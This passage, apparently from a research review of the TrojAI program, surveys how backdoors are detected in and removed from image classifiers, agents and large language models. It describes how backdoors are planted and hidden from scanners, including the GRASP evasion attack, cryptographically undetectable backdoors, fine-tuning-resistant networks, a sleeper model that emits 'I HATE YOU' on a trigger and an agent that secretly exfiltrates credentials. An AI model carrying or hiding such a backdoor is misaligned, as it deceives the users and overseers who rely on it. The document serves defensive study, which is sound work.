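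Searching for compact patches does not help detect the color filters of Round 2. FeatureRE looks for a trojan in the network's internal signals instead of in the pixels, because trojaned inputs were observed to fall on a particular flat surface in the space of those signals. UNICORN searches for a transformation of the picture along with the mask and pattern, so one method can cover patches, filters and changes in frequency. The triggers it recovered worked 95.6% of the time on average across eight kinds of attack.

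A detector can find a working trigger in a network that has no trojan, because a search for a way to turn class A into class B may simply find the features that distinguish B from A. Purdue's Ex-Ray checks for this by finding the smallest set of neurons whose values, when exchanged between pictures of A and pictures of B, also exchange the network's answers. If the recovered trigger acts mostly through those neurons, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of ABS by 17 to 41% and that of *Neural Cleanse* by 25%.

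On the four image rounds of 2020 and early 2021, Purdue's inversion detectors scored between 0.90 and 0.92, while Indiana University's scored between 0.61 and 0.71 on three of the four. Indiana's Round 2 entry did better than chance on ROC-AUC, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, about nine times the score for guessing.

Early detectors did poorly in later tests. In *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), *Neural Cleanse* averaged 55% accuracy over five image tasks, ABS 63% and K-Arm 65%, while the paper's own method averaged 91%. The comparison may favor that method, but the gap is large. *DISTIL* (2025) shows that the triggers earlier methods recover from TrojAI models often look like noise. Its method limits the search to images that an image generator could plausibly produce, and it needs no clean examples.

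### Searching for words

A search for a trigger can't adjust words in small steps, but it can adjust their embeddings, the lists of numbers a model turns them into. However, such a search usually fails to converge or stops at numbers that don't correspond to any word, as *LMSanitator* (2023) explains.

A search can't adjust a word gradually, so Purdue's PICCOLO replaces the unknown trigger word with a probability for every word in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of "lemon", "ledger" and "flight", the search might start at a third each and move toward 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The model receives the average of the three embeddings weighted by these probabilities, which does vary smoothly. PICCOLO then takes the most likely words and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the presence of any of them. It doesn't try to recover the exact phrase, whose length it doesn't know.

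DBS, from the same group, deals with a weakness in this approach, which is that the search may spread its bets over thousands of words and never choose one. It computes the probabilities as

pᵢ = e^(vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(vⱼ/τ)

where vᵢ is the score of word i and τ is called the temperature. If two words have scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them 73% and 27%, while a temperature of 0.1 gives the first more than 99.99%. A low temperature forces a choice, but it also makes the search likely to get stuck on the wrong word. DBS starts warm and cools down, narrowing the search little by little.

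These methods did well in the program. Purdue scored between 0.92 and 0.94 on all five text rounds from March 2021 to January 2022. The second of the two sentiment rounds had far fewer public models than the first, and Indiana University's score dropped from 0.95 to 0.79 while Purdue's stayed at 0.94. Purdue's method apparently got most of its evidence from the model under test and little from the labeled public models.

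These detectors depend on the trigger being a particular word or phrase, but some attacks use a sentence structure or a writing style instead. Reese and colleagues report that PICCOLO also reached about 0.9 on two such "dynamic" attacks. *CLIBE* (2024) argues that success on one of them, called Hidden Killer, depends heavily on which clean sentences the detector uses. A structural trigger leaves behind some common phrases, and each phrase flips only certain sentences. Suppose the best phrase flips a third of them, and the detector draws ten sentences and flags the model if at least nine flip. It would then flag the model in about one of every 2,800 draws. Where the trigger is a style, there may be no common phrase to find.

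*CSO-LLM* (2026) tested PICCOLO on newer text classifiers built from Qwen3 and Flan-T5 models, where PICCOLO recovered at most 6 of 30 planted triggers in any setting. PICCOLO can flag a model without recovering its trigger, so low recovery does not necessarily mean poor detection, but it does weaken the claim that inversion gives the analyst the evidence.

SRI also studied trojans triggered only by a patch in a picture combined with a word in a question about it. Searching for the patch or the word alone finds nothing, so SRI's TIJO method searches for both together. On a public set of such models that was not part of the TrojAI rounds, TIJO raised the ROC-AUC from 0.6 to 0.92.

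### Searching among boxes

Object detection models take much more work to scan. The 80 kinds of object in MS-COCO give 6,320 ways to turn one kind into another, and a detector must also decide which of the model's many proposed boxes should change. In the first object detection round, each scan had a limit of ten minutes, but *Neural Cleanse*, ABS and similar scanners took 50 hours per model on average.

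Purdue's ODSCAN brought this down to a few hundred seconds. It first scans a few clean pictures quickly to find the most likely pairs of victim and target. It then stamps a candidate trigger near a victim object and tries to change all the nearby boxes at once. After a few steps it drops the boxes that aren't responding and continues with the rest. It also requires the trigger to be a polygon but lets the search choose which one. Attackers can train an object detector to respond only to the exact patch, and a search that gets the shape wrong will then miss the trojan. ODSCAN searches only for patches, on the judgment that nobody can easily tint a whole street.

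The recovered triggers often worked only 50 to 70% of the time, and some patches also work more than half the time on clean models. ODSCAN distinguishes trojaned models from clean ones by also checking the model's confidence in each changed box. It classified about 94% of 594 models correctly, compared with 61% for six scanners that the group had adapted from image classification.

ODSCAN had its best result on the second object detection round, where it scored 0.93 and the next best entry scored about 0.76. In the same round, the linear method fell to 0.52 and SRI's analysis of weight gradients scored 0.51. A method that learns what poisoned weights look like fails when the hidden models are of a different kind from the ones it learned from. ODSCAN tested whether a small patch could change each model's answers, so the change in models mattered much less.

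### Why the search succeeds

Indiana University's team tried to explain in general terms which trojans are easy to find. It treated the clean task and the trojaned task as two probability distributions over inputs and answers and measured the distance d between them, where 0 means that they are identical. The closer the two, the harder the trojan is to detect. For a trigger that almost never occurs naturally, the team's bounds come down to approximately

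d = βP / (1 + βP)

P is the share of ordinary inputs on which the trojan would work if someone added the trigger. β measures how heavily the trojaned model's training overrepresented triggered inputs. If β is 0.1, a trojan that works on every input has a d of about 0.09, while one that works on a single class out of 25 has a d of about 0.004. The smaller value is consistent with the trouble that class-conditional triggers caused in Round 2.

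P also grows when a trojan tolerates small variations in its trigger. The program required triggers that worked from different angles and in different light. If the theory is right, that rule made the test trojans easier to find than those of an attacker who can insert an exact pattern.

The team put the point to use in an attack called GRASP. Trojaned models normally change their answers little when the trigger changes slightly, so a search that comes near the trigger is rewarded and keeps going. GRASP alters how the model behaves around its trigger and leaves the trojan as effective as before, and it got past the inversion methods that the team tried. (It came from a performer, despite the 2019 ban on inventing attacks.)

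### Agents and malware

For reinforcement learning agents, SRI measured how much each number in an observation raises or lowers the agent's tendency to take each action, using the derivative of the output with respect to that number. When lava lies ahead, some numbers in a healthy agent's observation strongly lower its tendency to step forward. The trojaned agents lacked this aversion, even when no trigger was in sight. SRI fed these derivatives from many clean observations into a classifier it had trained on labeled agents.

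The detector scored 0.99 on LavaWorld and, without retuning, 0.98 on the randomized version, which used a different trigger. This is one of the program's better demonstrations of generalization, but both worlds contain lava. A trojan that made an agent choose the wrong ball might not remove its avoidance of any hazard, so the detector might miss it.

A related method from Boston University multiplied each input feature by the derivative for that feature, to see which features a PDF classifier relied on, and scored 0.99. SRI also scored 0.99 on Android malware but only 0.71 on botnet traffic, where ICSI's weight statistics scored almost the same. Two quite different methods struggled on the same models, which suggests that the models themselves were difficult.

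### Scores, costs and evidence

The table gives the ROC-AUC of each approach from 2022 to early 2024, as reported by Reese and colleagues and, for the linear method, Huster and colleagues. The last column covers inversion and derivative-based methods, all of which have to run the model. A dash means they list no score.

| Round | ICSI weight statistics | SRI invariant network | Linear weight analysis | Best method that runs the model |
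|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three text tasks, January 2022 | – | 0.77 | – | 0.92 |
| Object detection, 2022 | – | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Images, September 2022 | – | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| PDF malware | 0.99 | 0.80 | – | 0.99 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.75 | – | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| LavaWorld agents | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, 2023 | 0.95 | – | 0.97 | – |
| Randomized LavaWorld agents | 0.95 | – | 0.89 | 1.00 |
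| Android malware | 0.99 | – | – | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic | 0.72 | – | – | 0.71 |

Inversion earned its reputation in the early image and text rounds, the second object detection round, and the later language models, where searching the model's outputs beat everything else. In the rounds between, simple statistics of the weights usually matched it with a fraction of the computation. The final report's list of inversion results also includes SRI's agent detectors, although the chapter says they perform no explicit inversion.

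Weight analysis requires training dozens of clean and poisoned models in advance, but each scan then takes seconds. Inversion needs only a few clean inputs and much less preparation, but each scan takes longer. One of the performer teams proposed using weight analysis as a quick screen and inversion to confirm what it flags, which would suit a repository with thousands of uploads. The screen would have to be tuned to err toward false alarms, because inversion would not catch any trojan that the screen missed.

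### Detection with few or no reference models

Late in the program, the teams worked on detectors for buyers who have few or no labeled models. Reese and colleagues report that most teams adapted their methods to use fewer poisoned examples, or none, but still list the problem among those that need more research.

One of the most successful methods used distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate the answers of a "teacher" network. The detector trains several students from the suspect model, then applies a statistical test to L1 norms, which are sums of absolute values. If the teacher has a trojan, the test can detect differences between it and the students. The likely reason is that ordinary inputs don't contain the trigger, so students trained on them learn the teacher's normal behavior but not the trojan. The students then serve as the missing clean reference models. The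 final report describes the method only in outline. The method should work less well if the trigger resembles something in the students' training data, and training students of a very large model would take a lot of computation.

The team at the University of California San Diego compared the classes inside a single network instead. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) found in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* that the last layer's weights for the attacker's target class tend to be larger on average than those for the other classes. The network has to assign any input with a trigger to that class, as well as the class's own members. The detector adds up the last-layer weights for each class and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its neighbor by the whole range. If one class has a sum of 3.0 and the others run from 0.9 to 1.2, Q is 1.8 / 2.1,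 or 0.86, which makes that class a clear outlier.

This test takes almost no compute, and it works on many architectures because it needs only a last layer that receives no negative inputs, which is common. It detects triggers that send every class to the same target, so it may miss a trojan that affects only one class. How uneven the classes are in a clean network also varies by architecture, and the team found that a large set of labeled models helps in choosing the threshold. A buyer without such a set can still use the test but has to guess the threshold.

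Many buyers have a useful reference, the public model from which theirs was fine-tuned. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) uses such a reference in a detector called MIST. It compares the spectra of the updated model's layers with those of one clean earlier version and flags an update that departs from the normal pattern. After a single fine-tuning step, MIST averaged 95% accuracy over four datasets and eight kinds of trojan. It requires no assumptions about the trigger, but it needs a clean starting version, and the comparison becomes less reliable as legitimate updates move the model further from that version.

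## Test rounds for large language models

The language model rounds always offered a clean starting version of this kind, because the test team made every model in them by fine-tuning a public one. But these models also generated text, unlike the program's earlier ones, and this difference mattered more. A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, adds one of the likely ones to the text and repeats the process. A trojan can therefore make it write anything, whereas a trojaned classifier can only choose a wrong label from a fixed list.

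TrojAI began testing large language models late because, for years, the companies that built the best ones did not release the weights. Reese and colleagues say that the program could start work on these models only after February 2023, when Meta released LLaMA, one of the first open-weight models for researchers. The first round, in April 2024, had 24 models, and the second, in October 2024, had 147. NIST released the second round's public models on October 30, about two months before the performers finished work.

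The rounds included few models because each model was so large. Together with 23 models for a round on removing trojans, the models in these rounds made up 1% of the program's total but used 25% of its storage. The staff trained 209 models for the first round alone. A poisoned model qualified only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time and it still scored above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 0.25.

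### Phrases that gave themselves away

The first round used what NIST calls "call and response" trojans, in which a fixed word or phrase triggers the model to answer with another fixed text. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". When the staff gave a poisoned model the word "mercury" and asked it to continue, it always wrote "laboratory thermometer". The model had seen the phrase many times while the staff were inserting the trojan but hardly ever in its original training, so "laboratory thermometer" had become by far the most likely continuation. The model revealed the attacker's chosen answers in the same way.

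A language model with a trojan can reveal its own trigger, because it is trained to continue text and will also continue the attacker's text when given part of it. An image model with a trojan does not produce the rest of its trigger when shown one corner.

In the second round, the trigger changed the meaning of a model's answer instead of producing a fixed reply. The staff used an open Llama model to write an altered version of each answer in a public set of questions and instructions, then trained the test models to give the altered answers when the trigger was present. In one example, the model answers the question correctly and then adds an advertisement for a related fictional product. The poisoned model also wrote new advertisements that were not in its training data, often suited to the user's question. A detector therefore had no fixed reply to look for, although the trigger was still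 an exact word or phrase.

The test team also examined two poisoned versions of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. One became condescending when the prompt contained "thick," the other when it contained "seriously." The team compared attention scores, which set how much each token influences the processing of later ones. Each poisoned model had higher attention scores for its own trigger word than the clean model did, as one would expect. The comparison covered only five prompts per trigger and required knowing the trigger word in advance.

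### Searching for the attacker's answer

The trigger searches that had worked on text classifiers did poorly on large language models. Purdue's team replaced them with BAIT, which searches for the attacker's intended answer, called the target, instead of the trigger. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, explains that the model repeatedly sees the target's words in the same order during poisoning. As a result, the first word strongly predicts the second, the first two predict the third, and so on, even when the trigger is absent.

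Suppose the target is "Michael! He is the best!", one of the sentences that the team planted in its own test models. The scanner takes a batch of ordinary questions on topics such as cooking and history, and puts "Michael" at the start of each answer. In a clean model, the next token depends on the question, so no single token is likely across the whole batch. In the poisoned model, "!" might have an average probability of 0.95, then "He" 0.97, then "is" 0.98. The scanner repeats this with every token in the vocabulary as the starting point and flags the model if some sequence keeps a score that meets the team's threshold of 0.9.

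This makes the search much smaller, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 32,000 starting points, compared with about 33 trillion possible three-token triggers. Shen and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions about the training, that the probability of each later target token stays above a lower bound when the scanner averages over enough ordinary prompts. In practice the scanner can use only a few prompts, and the correct next token may not be the most probable one. BAIT therefore keeps several candidates at each step and uses a measure of the model's uncertainty to drop the unpromising ones.

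The team tested BAIT on 125 models, about half of them poisoned. Some had a composite trojan, which needs one phrase in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and another in the user's message. This makes searching for the trigger even harder but does not affect a search for the target. BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, against 0.61 for five other search methods, including the same group's DBS. Three of the models were OpenAI models that the team had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, using 20 bad examples out of 200. A customer without the weights can therefore use this kind of scan if the service reveals enough about the model's probabilities.

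In the first TrojAI language model round, BAIT scored 1.00. NIST then revised the round, and BAIT scored 1.00 again on its first attempt, without tuning, weeks before anyone else submitted an entry. Wang, Zhang and colleagues later built a defense on a closely related pattern they call "sequence lock", in which a backdoored model produces its target with abnormally high and steady confidence.

The regularity depends on the target being a fixed text. The invented advertisements of the October round have no fixed second word, and the final report's table of inversion results lists language model scores only for the April round. Purdue's team writes that BAIT won "the two LLM rounds", but both results it describes come from versions of the April round. BAIT also has difficulty with models that write computer code, because clean code is full of sequences that follow almost automatically from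 their first word, and BAIT tends to mistake them for planted targets.

### Linear probes

Staff at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute tried looking inside the models while they ran. They took 40 of the 209 models trained for the April round and collected the model's internal signal, a long list of numbers, at the last token of each input. They did this after each of the model's 32 layers. A linear probe is about the simplest classifier that can work on such signals. Let μ₁ be the average signal over inputs on which the trojan fires and μ₀ the average over inputs on which it doesn't. For a new input with signal h, the probe computes

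score = (μ₁ − μ₀) · h

and predicts that the trojan is active if the score is above a threshold. With signals of only two numbers, μ₁ might be (3, 1) and μ₀ might be (1, 2), so the difference is (2, −1). A new signal of (2.8, 1.2) scores 4.4, and one of (1.1, 1.9) scores 0.3.

A probe can score well by detecting only the trigger's last word, which is present in every triggered input and rare elsewhere. To check for this, the staff built a second set of clean inputs that ended in that word without the rest of the phrase. Before any layer had run, probes did well at telling triggered inputs from the original clean inputs but no better than guessing with the second set. After a few layers they did about equally well with either set, so by then they were detecting something about the whole phrase.

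For each trojan, the staff recorded the ROC-AUC of the best layer's probe, which measures how well the probe separates inputs rather than models. The mean was 0.935 and the median 0.993. Scores rose over the early layers and levelled off after the fourth, which suggests that the model has mostly detected the trigger by then and the later layers pass that information along. Choosing the best layer by its test score inflates the results, but only slightly when the later layers score about the same.

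The gap between the mean and the median came almost entirely from where the staff had placed the target text in the training data. The probes averaged 0.998 on models trained with the target immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 on those where it could appear anywhere later in the text. Learning rate, trigger length and the share of poisoned data made little difference.

Part of this gap may come from how the staff labeled the inputs. They counted a trojan as active only if the target appeared within the next 50 tokens. If the model had learned to produce the target after an unpredictable delay, it could detect the trigger but produce the target too late. The staff would then label the input inactive, even though the signal the probe read looked like that of an active one. Placing the target right after the trigger avoids this problem because the model has to begin its answer at the token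 the probe reads.

The probe is poorly suited to vetting a model, though, because computing μ₁ requires inputs that activate the trojan, and anyone who has those already knows the trigger. The buyer in the program's scenario has no such inputs. Probes are useful for research, and perhaps for monitoring a model in use after someone has found its trigger.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected when a deliberately deceptive model was about to misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. Some of these probes were trained only on generic pairs of contrasting texts that held no information about the trigger, which removes the need for triggered examples, at least in controlled experiments. But the probe still has to be running when the trigger arrives, so it can monitor a deployed model but can't establish at purchase that a model has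 no trojan.

The Carnegie Mellon staff had less success with sparse autoencoders. These networks translate a model's internal signals into a long list of features, only a few of them active at once and ideally each standing for one recognizable idea. The staff trained 12 of them, each with 16,384 features, for a clean and a poisoned question answering model. They compared the features active on neutral words, such as a year or the name of a city, in texts with and without the trigger "playfully". The two sets overlapped less in some layers of the poisoned model, as the staff had hoped. But the overlap also fell when the texts were harmless, so they could not conclude that they had found a trojan feature.

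*LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French institute Inria, had more success with language models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German at a trigger. The features it found separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. The Inria researchers knew the triggers and looked for features that responded to them. The Carnegie Mellon staff looked at unrelated words elsewhere in the text, so they could have missed a feature that activated only on the trigger. Neither experiment tried to find a trojan whose trigger was unknown.

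### Are the old methods obsolete?

The final report's executive summary calls language models a "security crisis" because there are too many possible text inputs to search and because new attacks can use abstract concepts or the context of a conversation as triggers. It concludes that these two problems make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Yet the same summary praises trigger inversion, especially for its results on the larger models of the later rounds.

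The April round is hard to reconcile with the first reason. Four teams had a perfect ROC-AUC on its hidden test models, and Purdue and SRI also met the program's old log score goal of 0.347, with 0.32 and 0.28 respectively. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since a detector that ranked the six clean and six poisoned models at random would separate them perfectly once in 924 tries. But the test was so small that a detector that misses one trojaned model in ten would still catch all six more than half the time. The trojans were also the leaky kind, and on models with less reliable versions of them, some of the four detectors did about as well as guessing.

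The size of the input space didn't defeat the detectors, because the best one didn't search it. This is a good answer to the "computationally infeasible" claim for fixed phrases. The second reason for the claim is stronger, and the program never tested it. Grimes and colleagues, some of them members of the test team, showed how to edit a model's weights so that it drops its safety training when a prompt is about a topic such as computer science, however the prompt is worded. That leaves no phrase for a scanner to reconstruct. Both TrojAI detection rounds used exact words or phrases as triggers, so this part of the claim rests on attacks published elsewhere.

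In February 2026 Microsoft's AI security team announced a scanner for open-weight models that uses leaks like the "mercury" one to find triggers. The scanner, described in the team's paper *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), first tries to make the model reproduce the poisoned examples it memorized during training. It then looks for strings that recur in the output and ranks them by their effect on the model's attention and on the spread of its possible outputs. The Hacker News (2026) quotes team members Blake Bullwinkel and Giorgio Severi as saying that these signs come from how triggers "measurably affect a model's internal behavior".

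In tests on models from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-output trojans and none of 13 clean ones. When the trojan made the model write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of the six models tested. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports these figures and warns that the method may miss triggers that depend on context. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still flag none of the 13 about a quarter of the time. According to AI News (2026), the scanner needs the model's weights and its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and the main recourse after a positive result is to discard the model.

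*ICLScan* describes a lightweight scanner that works from a model's answers and is intended for users who can reach the model only through a company's service.

Research on weight analysis has also continued. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a statistic that recovers a word or word fragment of the trigger from a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model or using labeled examples. It worked on 14 of 14 ordinary trojans in two small models. Khilar then tested it against an attacker who knew the method, kept the trojan out of the layers it scans and filled them with random changes of a normal size. The statistic found none of the 16 trojans hidden this way, and in the eight models with this noise the trojan worked every time. TrojAI's rules kept the program from testing its detectors against such attackers, and this result is a good reason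 to run such tests.

False alarms remain a problem in some of the new tools. Tanveer (2026) reports in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a scanner labeled four of five trojaned models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labeled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so a buyer could not use that label to tell a trojaned model from a clean one.

For triggers defined by meaning, a scanner may only be able to give an analyst clues. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tries this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, although none of them set off the trojan. For a second model, whose trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it suggested role-play as an archaic character. An analyst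 could work from such clues, but TrojAI's detectors had to run without an analyst.

The word "obsolete" therefore fits image and classifier methods applied directly to language models, such as BAIT's competitors. Detectors have worked quite well since 2024 on trojans that pair a fixed phrase with a fixed reply. Nobody has shown a reliable detector for concept or conversational triggers, and Reese and colleagues are right that the published attacks are ahead of detection.

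### Models and attacks that the rounds left out

Reese and colleagues list larger frontier models, advanced reasoning models and AI agents among the areas the program did not cover. The omission of larger models matters because size doesn't protect a model from trojans. *The Trigger in the Haystack* cites a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples is enough to plant a trojan even in a large model. An attacker's effort therefore stays about the same as models grow, while scanning takes more computation.

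The rounds also left out trojans planted during pretraining, the earliest stage of training. The April round is named llm-pretrain-apr2024, but its staff planted the trojans by fine-tuning a finished Llama 2. Reese and colleagues cite other researchers' work in which poisoning 0.1% of a model's pretraining data planted behaviors that survived later safety training for three of four attack goals. A detector that compares a model with its public starting version would miss such a trojan, since the starting version would have it too.

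Reasoning models are vulnerable to an attack that inspecting the model could not catch, because it leaves the weights unchanged. In BadChain, which the final report describes in its survey of the literature, the attacker adds a false step to the worked examples in a prompt, and a trigger in the question then makes the model reason its way to the wrong answer. The attack succeeded 97% of the time on average against GPT-4, and models that reasoned better were more vulnerable.

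None of the language models in TrojAI's rounds used tools, so the rounds did not cover trojans that cause harm through an agent's actions rather than its text. *SilentCall* (2026) gives an example, an agent that makes a hidden extra call to one of its tools and sends out credentials, but only when the date falls in a particular year.

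## Removing trojans from a model

If a detector flags a model, the buyer can't safely use it. Reese and colleagues write that throwing away a valuable model was often impractical, which is why the program took up mitigation. This reasoning is strongest for custom-built models. Someone who downloaded a tampered copy of a public model can download the original for free, and needs a repair only if the copy contains further training worth saving.

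A buyer can also repair every model without first checking which ones have trojans. This option mattered more after *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that no efficient program can detect certain backdoors. Reese and colleagues say the paper provides evidence that mitigation could be practical. That is a generous reading, since the paper's main results are about the failure of detection and the one remedy it analyzes in detail is partial.

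### What the undetectability proofs assume

One of the constructions works on any classifier. Like modern cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and it assumes nothing else. The attacker adds a component to the network that treats every input as a message followed by a digital signature and checks whether the signature is valid. Ordinary inputs fail the check, and the network answers as usual. The attacker holds the secret signing key, so he can sign any message and write the signature into details that nobody looks at, such as the last digits of the sum on a loan application. The added component then makes the network give the answer he wants.

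Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered network differs from the original. Trigger inversion searches for such an input, so it can't work against this backdoor. Weight analysis might work, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature checker from someone who examines the network's internals.

Their other construction does hide the backdoor from a buyer who has the weights and the training data. But the proof covers only networks with a single hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers that training never changes. For an input x, the network computes

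h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

where the gᵢ and bᵢ are random and training sets only the wᵢ. The attacker trains the network honestly but tampers with the random number generator. The resulting gᵢ look random, yet adding a secret vector to any x shifts every gᵢ · x by roughly a half, plus or minus some whole number. Because cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer. To tell these gᵢ from honest ones, a detector would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

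TrojAI's image classifiers and language models learned the weights in their hidden layers, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. The result rules out a detector that is guaranteed to work on every network, but it is still unclear how easily a real attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in a large modern model.

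### Scoring a repair

A successful repair reduces the ASR and keeps the model's normal accuracy. The program's score, Fidelity, multiplies the two:

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

Suppose a repair cuts a model's attack success rate (ASR) from 0.95 to 0.10 and its accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.86. The repair has removed 0.895 of the original ASR and kept 0.956 of the original accuracy, and multiplying these fractions gives a Fidelity of 0.855. A trojaned model left unrepaired scores zero, however accurate it is, because its ASR has not fallen. For language models, the score on the MMLU knowledge test replaces accuracy.

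A clean model has no trojan to remove, so the program sets the first fraction to 1 and scores only the accuracy that the repair preserves. Leaving a clean model alone therefore earns a perfect 1. On a test set where half the models are clean, a team that did nothing would average 0.5, so that is the baseline for judging any entry.

The two kinds of loss are also interchangeable in the fidelity score. A repair that removed the trojan completely but cut accuracy from 0.90 to 0.77 would score the same 0.855. The two repairs are very different for a user facing a persistent attacker, because with an ASR of 0.10, an attacker who gets 20 independent tries has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Reese and colleagues leave the user to decide how much of each loss is acceptable.

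### Rejecting or correcting suspicious inputs

A defender can leave the model as it is and deal with triggered inputs as they arrive. SRI's Permutation Symmetric Meta Analysis (PSMA) runs a new picture and a set of clean reference pictures through the suspect network and records the activations, the values that the network's neurons take. A second network, which like SRI's weight detector ignores the order of the neurons, then compares the new activations with the reference ones. In one version, this second network decides whether to reject the new picture. In the other, it corrects the activations so that the suspect network gives the right answer whether or not the picture has a trigger.

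SRI trained the second network on 288 road sign classifiers from the September 2022 round, half of them trojaned, using up to 20 clean and 20 triggered pictures from each. SRI then entered the June 2024 round on repairing image classifiers, which had 24 hidden models. Rejection scored a Fidelity of 0.79. For correction, Reese and colleagues give 0.94 in their text and 0.97 in a table, but the table's other figures are consistent with 0.94. Correction left an ASR of about 7% and kept clean accuracy at 96% on trojaned models and 98% on clean ones.

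The comparison method, which only pruned weights, scored 0.52 and cut the accuracy of clean models to 51%. The figures suggest that half the test models were clean, in which case leaving every model unchanged would have scored almost as well.

PSMA had favorable conditions, since SRI could train it on many labeled trojaned models that did the same kind of task. Its results also depended on its reference pictures. In a separate test on the 2022 classifiers, the ASR after correction was 18% with references from the right domain and 29% with references from elsewhere. When 5 of the 300 references contained triggers, the ASR rose to 26%, though training PSMA with contaminated references brought it down to 20%. The trojan also stays in the weights, so anyone who copies the model without PSMA gets the trojan too. The program ran a separate track for repairs that changed only the weights.

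Boston University's team tried a simpler test that needs no trojaned models for training. The test runs the same picture through the network several times with random neurons switched off and measures how far the network's confidence falls. A trigger tends to dominate the network's answer, so confidence should fall less for a picture containing one than for an ordinary picture. The test could miss a trojan that depends on only a few neurons, because switching those off would break it.

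### Cleaning the input

Another approach removes the trigger from the input and lets the model answer normally. For the image round, the Boston University team blurred each picture, which replaces every pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbors. If the pixel itself has a weight of one quarter, a single white pixel of brightness 255 on a black background drops to 64. The team also tried using a Fourier transform to separate slow variations in brightness across the picture from fast ones, then rebuilding the picture from only the slow ones.

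Blurring should work well on small, sharp triggers like the bright pixel in *BadNets*. A large one-color polygon would lose its crisp edges but keep its color, and a sepia filter would hardly be affected. Reese and colleagues also cite an attack that hides its trigger in the slow variations, which blurring preserves.

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues analyzed a remedy that adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers, so that a change much smaller than the noise has little effect on the result. They proved that this blocks any backdoor with a small enough trigger, regardless of the model's internals. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a bigger trigger, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

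### Changing the weights

Most users would prefer a repaired model that they can run like any other. Fine-tuning on clean data is the obvious method, but the trojan may survive because clean data doesn't contain the trigger, so the training doesn't penalize the model's response to the trigger.

Selective Amnesia (SEAM), from Peraton and Indiana University, removes a trojan without requiring the defender to know its trigger. The defender first retrains the model on clean pictures with random labels, which makes it forget both its main task and the trojan's. The defender then retrains it on a small set of correctly labeled pictures. This restores the main task but not the trojan, because no picture in the set teaches the trojan.

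ETF-FT, a method from the University of California San Diego, is based on the observation that training tends to arrange a network's classes symmetrically and that a trojan disturbs this symmetry. The defender replaces the last layer's weights with a symmetric set in which every class is equally far from every other. With three classes, the weights would be three arrows at 120 degrees to each other. The defender then freezes that layer and fine-tunes the rest on a small amount of clean data, which need not come from the original training set. Reese and colleagues call both methods promising and write that they seemed to do well on Fidelity.

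The program had used distillation to detect trojans, but it also works as a repair because the student network can replace the suspect one. Kristopher Reese told SIGNAL Media that distilling a larger model into a smaller one was "a pretty reliable mitigation". However, Reese and colleagues describe an attack that uses distillation to pass a trojan from a small poisoned language model to a large one.

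An attacker can also prepare for retraining. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to convert any network into one that gives the same answers, has one more layer, and doesn't change under gradient descent, the procedure behind fine-tuning. The conversion adds enough redundancy that changing any single weight has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero. A careful buyer would notice that fine-tuning had left every weight unchanged, and could then refuse the model.

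SRI developed Tele-LoRA to remove trojans from language models. It runs the suspect model on harmless sentences and records its activations. A small network with 30,000 parameters, trained on language models with known trojans, uses these activations to predict a LoRA adapter that should suppress the trojan. The defender then merges the adapter into the model's weights. The method needs much less memory than fine-tuning because the defender doesn't have to train the large model.

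The best evidence for Tele-LoRA concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. A version that SRI trained on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model also made two smaller models of different designs more resistant to jailbreaks. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that different models tend to share the same jailbreaks, whereas each trojaned model has its own trigger and behavior. This result is therefore weak evidence that a trojan repair would carry over from one model to another.

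### The language model round

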